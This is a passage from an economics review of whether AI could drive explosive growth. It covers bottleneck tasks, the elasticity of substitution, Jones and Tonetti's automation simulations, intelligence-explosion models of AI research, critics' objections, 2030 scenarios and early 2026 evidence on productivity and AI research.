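Even very capable AI might leave some work to people. Korinek's suggested examples are childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, where customers may care that a person does the work. If all such work were a weak link, growth would remain limited.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that it need not be. The paper separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As restated in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the quantity of the task or the value of one more unit of it. The haircuts in the first section are a bottleneck because buyers want one with every shirt. The value of supplementary work stays limited however rich the economy becomes.

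Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power (compute). As compute grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output then grows with compute, wages approach the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero. So the survival of some human jobs would not by itself show that growth was limited. But if people insisted on human musicians and would pay ever more for them, live music would be a bottleneck that computers could not remove, and Restrepo's assumption would fail.

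Bara drops that assumption for physical work. If machines can never do some essential physical task, labour keeps a constant share of income in the case with σ = 1. If machines can do the task but need far more compute for it, people keep it only for a time. In Bara's illustration, physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22% a year. Machines then take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If compute doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has, machines would take over physical work after 22 years.

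### The same dispute inside AI research

Economists now apply these models to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without more people or compute, from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. As the fourth example showed, neither would guarantee an explosion in economic output.

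*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the usual test for whether fully automated research would keep accelerating. Better algorithms allow the same computers to run more AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms further. This process should keep accelerating if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown.

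Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this treats quality and quantity of research as interchangeable, as if enough first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli instead applies the 2017 task model to AI research, with a fixed amount of compute in place of capital and σ below 1. AI can improve in capability (the share of research tasks it can do) or efficiency (the work it does per unit of compute on those tasks). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back, as in Baumol's cost disease, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

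The 2017 model fixes θ in advance, whereas in Tadepalli's model every advance in AI automates more research tasks, so θ rises as progress speeds up. AI progress can therefore explode even though σ is below 1 and the last task is never automated. An explosion requires full automation only if automation does not speed up in this way.

Tadepalli measures both kinds of progress against the growth of research staff at AI companies, and a ratio above 1 passes the test. For efficiency, the ratio is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability estimate is based on the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it, so each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

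Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across the published evidence, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37% of simulations, only efficiency falls short, and in 7% only capability does. The usual obstacle is therefore a shortage of AI labour rather than the tasks that still need people. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress.

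The calculation includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments are essential and compute is fixed, adding AI researchers would eventually achieve little, even if they could do every task that people do now.

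## What the evidence says about substitution, the last human tasks and the speed of change

Economists in this debate use much the same equations but disagree about how low σ is and whether AI will raise it, whether some essential task will always need people, and how fast machines will take over the other tasks. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected expert forecasts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that the experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about the pace of AI progress.

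### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of σ across all tasks, so they infer an upper limit from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. Sebastian Gechert and co-authors reviewed these estimates and argue for an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms can shift towards tasks that need little labour or give some human tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses but σ covers only the first, so σ should be lower than the estimates. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ.

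Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute. The value goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates go above 1. Charles Jones, a coauthor, used 0.3 in another paper the same year. In the first section's calculation, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work from 19% of GDP to 50%.

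Computers provide a separate check. If σ is below 1, their share of income should fall as they get cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's data, their share of business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even though firms now use far more computing power.

This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3. Suppose the price of computing had fallen 100-fold since 2000. With σ = 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have fallen to less than 0.2%. It actually fell by less than a third, which under the same assumptions would imply a σ of about 0.9. If σ is really 0.3, new uses for computers must have made up the difference. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this, but the income share alone is not enough to determine how much of the effect came from new uses.

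All these estimates also come from a time when machines did some of the tasks in a job and people did the rest. If AI can do the whole job, it can take over the weak links too, and a low σ no longer keeps workers necessary for production. AI might also raise σ if firms that designed their work around people find ways to do without the slow steps. The estimates reflect fairly modest changes in wages and machine prices, and may not hold if cognitive work becomes a thousand times cheaper.

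### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into two parts. The first, the baseline, covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth besides machines. The second comes from machines improving faster than people, and it equals the difference between their rates of improvement multiplied by the capital share.

Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. In American private business, it grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Automation raised this productivity by letting workers concentrate on fewer tasks. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year and σ = 0.3, this effect is 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year over the same period and the capital share averaged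 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The calculation assumes that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the other human tasks. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The automation rate is harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a research tool built on a language model, to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By Deep Research's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The lists contain only tasks that already existed in 1950, so they miss new work people have taken up since.

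Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks. The products of machines would have become so cheap that the capital share fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have added very little. The private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth. The losses are smaller in the individual industries. Agriculture would have lost 28% since 1950. Since 1987, computers would have lost 20%, and motor vehicles, retail and software between 50% and 57%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

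Almost all of this gain comes after a task is automated, as the machine keeps improving. Firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. Switching to an AI system that had only just become cheaper than a person would likewise save almost nothing.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. At σ = 0.1 it falls to 57%, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, which implies that TFP would have fallen without further automation. If the true automation rate is half what the language model estimated, the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the advantage at 5 points or more across the sectors they studied, but by March they had lowered the minimum to 3. They plan to repeat the language-model exercise many times to estimate its margin of error. Until then,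 the claim that machines improve faster than people is better supported than any estimate of how much faster.

### Two simulations, each with three endings

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Machines take over a task once they are cheaper than workers, and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, machines improve at the historical rate for private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines' advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

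Each simulation has three possible endings. Machines may take over every task by some date, the human share of tasks may shrink towards zero without reaching it, or humans may keep doing about 3% of tasks forever.

If the historical pattern continues, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend. How automation ends makes no visible difference for about 75 years. Growth then explodes under full automation, but falls to 0.5% a year if some tasks permanently require humans, because that is the assumed rate at which people improve. In the middle case, if the population grows by 1% a year, growth slowly rises towards a ceiling of 19% a year, nearly ten times the present rate.

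In the paper's March version, if all machines improve like computers, growth nears 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks still require people. Jones gave newer figures in a talk in May and called the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rapid, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

| Version (2026) | Historical pattern: income in 2060, relative to trend | Fast case: growth in 2040 | Fast case: income in 2050, relative to trend |
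|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, February | 1.19 | – | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, March | 1.13 | 9.6% | 7.4 |
| Jones, May | 1.15 | 13.0% | 23.5 |

The slow case has hardly changed between versions, but simulated income for 2050 in the fast case tripled within two months. The fast case also starts in 2020, with growth already at 4.7%. The American economy has grown much more slowly on average since 2020, so such an acceleration would have to start later than in the simulation.

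Some of the acceleration in the slow case does not come from AI. In the March version, productivity from unexplained sources initially falls by 0.6% a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this decline gradually stops.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi), the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Growth settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 on the historical pattern and 2.06 in the fast case. They also give an approximation:

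Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth of total output.

With the historical values, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/(1 − σ))/3%, which reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32. Above that value, the long-run result is explosive instead of bounded. At σ = 0.5, Φ would be 1.3, but the explosion would still be about 170 years away by another of Jones and Tonetti's approximations, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth). Growth this century depends much more on the speed of automation, since the two simulations use the same σ and their results differ widely because machines improve at different rates.

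### What the critics would change

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the analysis as a way of measuring past automation but argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. For example, the model assumes that a single stock of ideas improves all machines at once. Coey expects firms to target their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe one way this could work. When tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. But firms also had good reason to target bottlenecks in the past, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of this effect.

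Coey also doubts that the research feedback φ will stay at −2, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. Even a small increase would matter, because Φ exceeds 1 once φ rises above about −1.85, with everything else unchanged. If φ were −0.67, the previous section's estimate after removing the decline in researchers' average ability, Φ would be 1.7 and the explosion would be about 70 years away. The model also cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular, since it treats all ideas alike.

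Coey also argues that, in the ending where some tasks stay human, people who used AI in those tasks might improve by much more than 0.5% a year, the figure Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection". The model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines. Long-run growth in this ending equals the workers' rate of improvement, so if they became 2% better each year, growth would settle at 2%.

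The blog Bayesian Investor published a more direct criticism in July 2026. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, and argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably do some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, with general-purpose robots doing the physical work. Energy would then limit growth more than labour does.

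The critique targets the assumption that matters most in the simulations, the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti's data also end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. But the blogger offers little evidence for the robots, relying mainly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and assuming that physical work will follow the same pattern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, but the tasks it measures mostly involve software.

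Jones's own examples suggest slower change. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for robot cars in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. Reading scans was only one of their tasks. These examples are a reason not to assume that a job will disappear when one of its tasks is automated, though they mostly involve systems built for a single purpose, and the blogger's argument depends on AI having become more general. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and political systems may also be weak links, and better robots would not necessarily make them change faster.

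### Growth by 2030

The scenarios that Korinek, Charles Jones and their co-authors published in September 2026 show how much depends on the speed of change, even over a few years. In them, AI takes over cognitive work but not physical work, and σ is 0.5. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the scenarios' assumptions, with tasks weighted by pay and any new tasks for people left out.

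| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Human work that AI automates by 2030 | Share of remaining human work automated each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 9% | 2.4% |
| Extreme | +32% | 27% | 8.6% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical automation rate was 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. The rate in the extreme scenario is about twice the computer industry's, and slightly above the 8% rate at which the capital share approached 100% in the previous section's example. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, even though tasks are complements and people still do all the physical work.

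Cognitive automation alone could not sustain such growth indefinitely, because cognitive occupations employ only 62% of workers. Faster research does not sustain it either. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, since research still depends on physical tasks. But Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback from research to further automation. Their model therefore cannot produce a singularity, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Davidson and colleagues' model includes more of this feedback. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that this model allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

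Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and financial data do little to narrow the range. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find that AI investment is consistent with a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030. They estimate expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. These estimates reflect what investors may expect, which could be wrong.

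### What the 2026 data can show

So far, AI has had little measurable effect on productivity. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is evidence against forecasts of a large effect by 2026, but not against faster growth later. In Jones's slow simulation, income is only 4% above trend in 2040, and the scenarios for 2030 hardly differ until after 2027. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* also warns that lasting effects of a new technology can take years to appear in output and productivity data.

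A productivity boom would not settle the question either. Syverson (2026) points out that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, brought periods of faster productivity growth. This is compatible with Jones's steady 2% trend if the faster growth was temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which raised the level of productivity permanently but raised productivity growth only until most people had adopted the bulb. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question, because a technology that keeps improving research could raise growth for longer.

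The data on research contain evidence for both views. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. This is what one would expect if research tasks are complements. But the survey relies on scientists' own impressions and cannot show whether people will still do the testing and checking in ten years.

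At least one of the weak links in Jones's essay, deciding which hypothesis to test, already looks less certain to remain a bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a similar skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

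This result is also relevant to the shortage of compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considered one of the biggest potential bottlenecks in AI research. If AI needs fewer experiments to reach the same result, a fixed supply of compute produces more results. But all eight tasks were in AI research, where experiments run on computers. In medicine or materials science, choosing better experiments can reduce the number needed, but each one may still take months of physical work.
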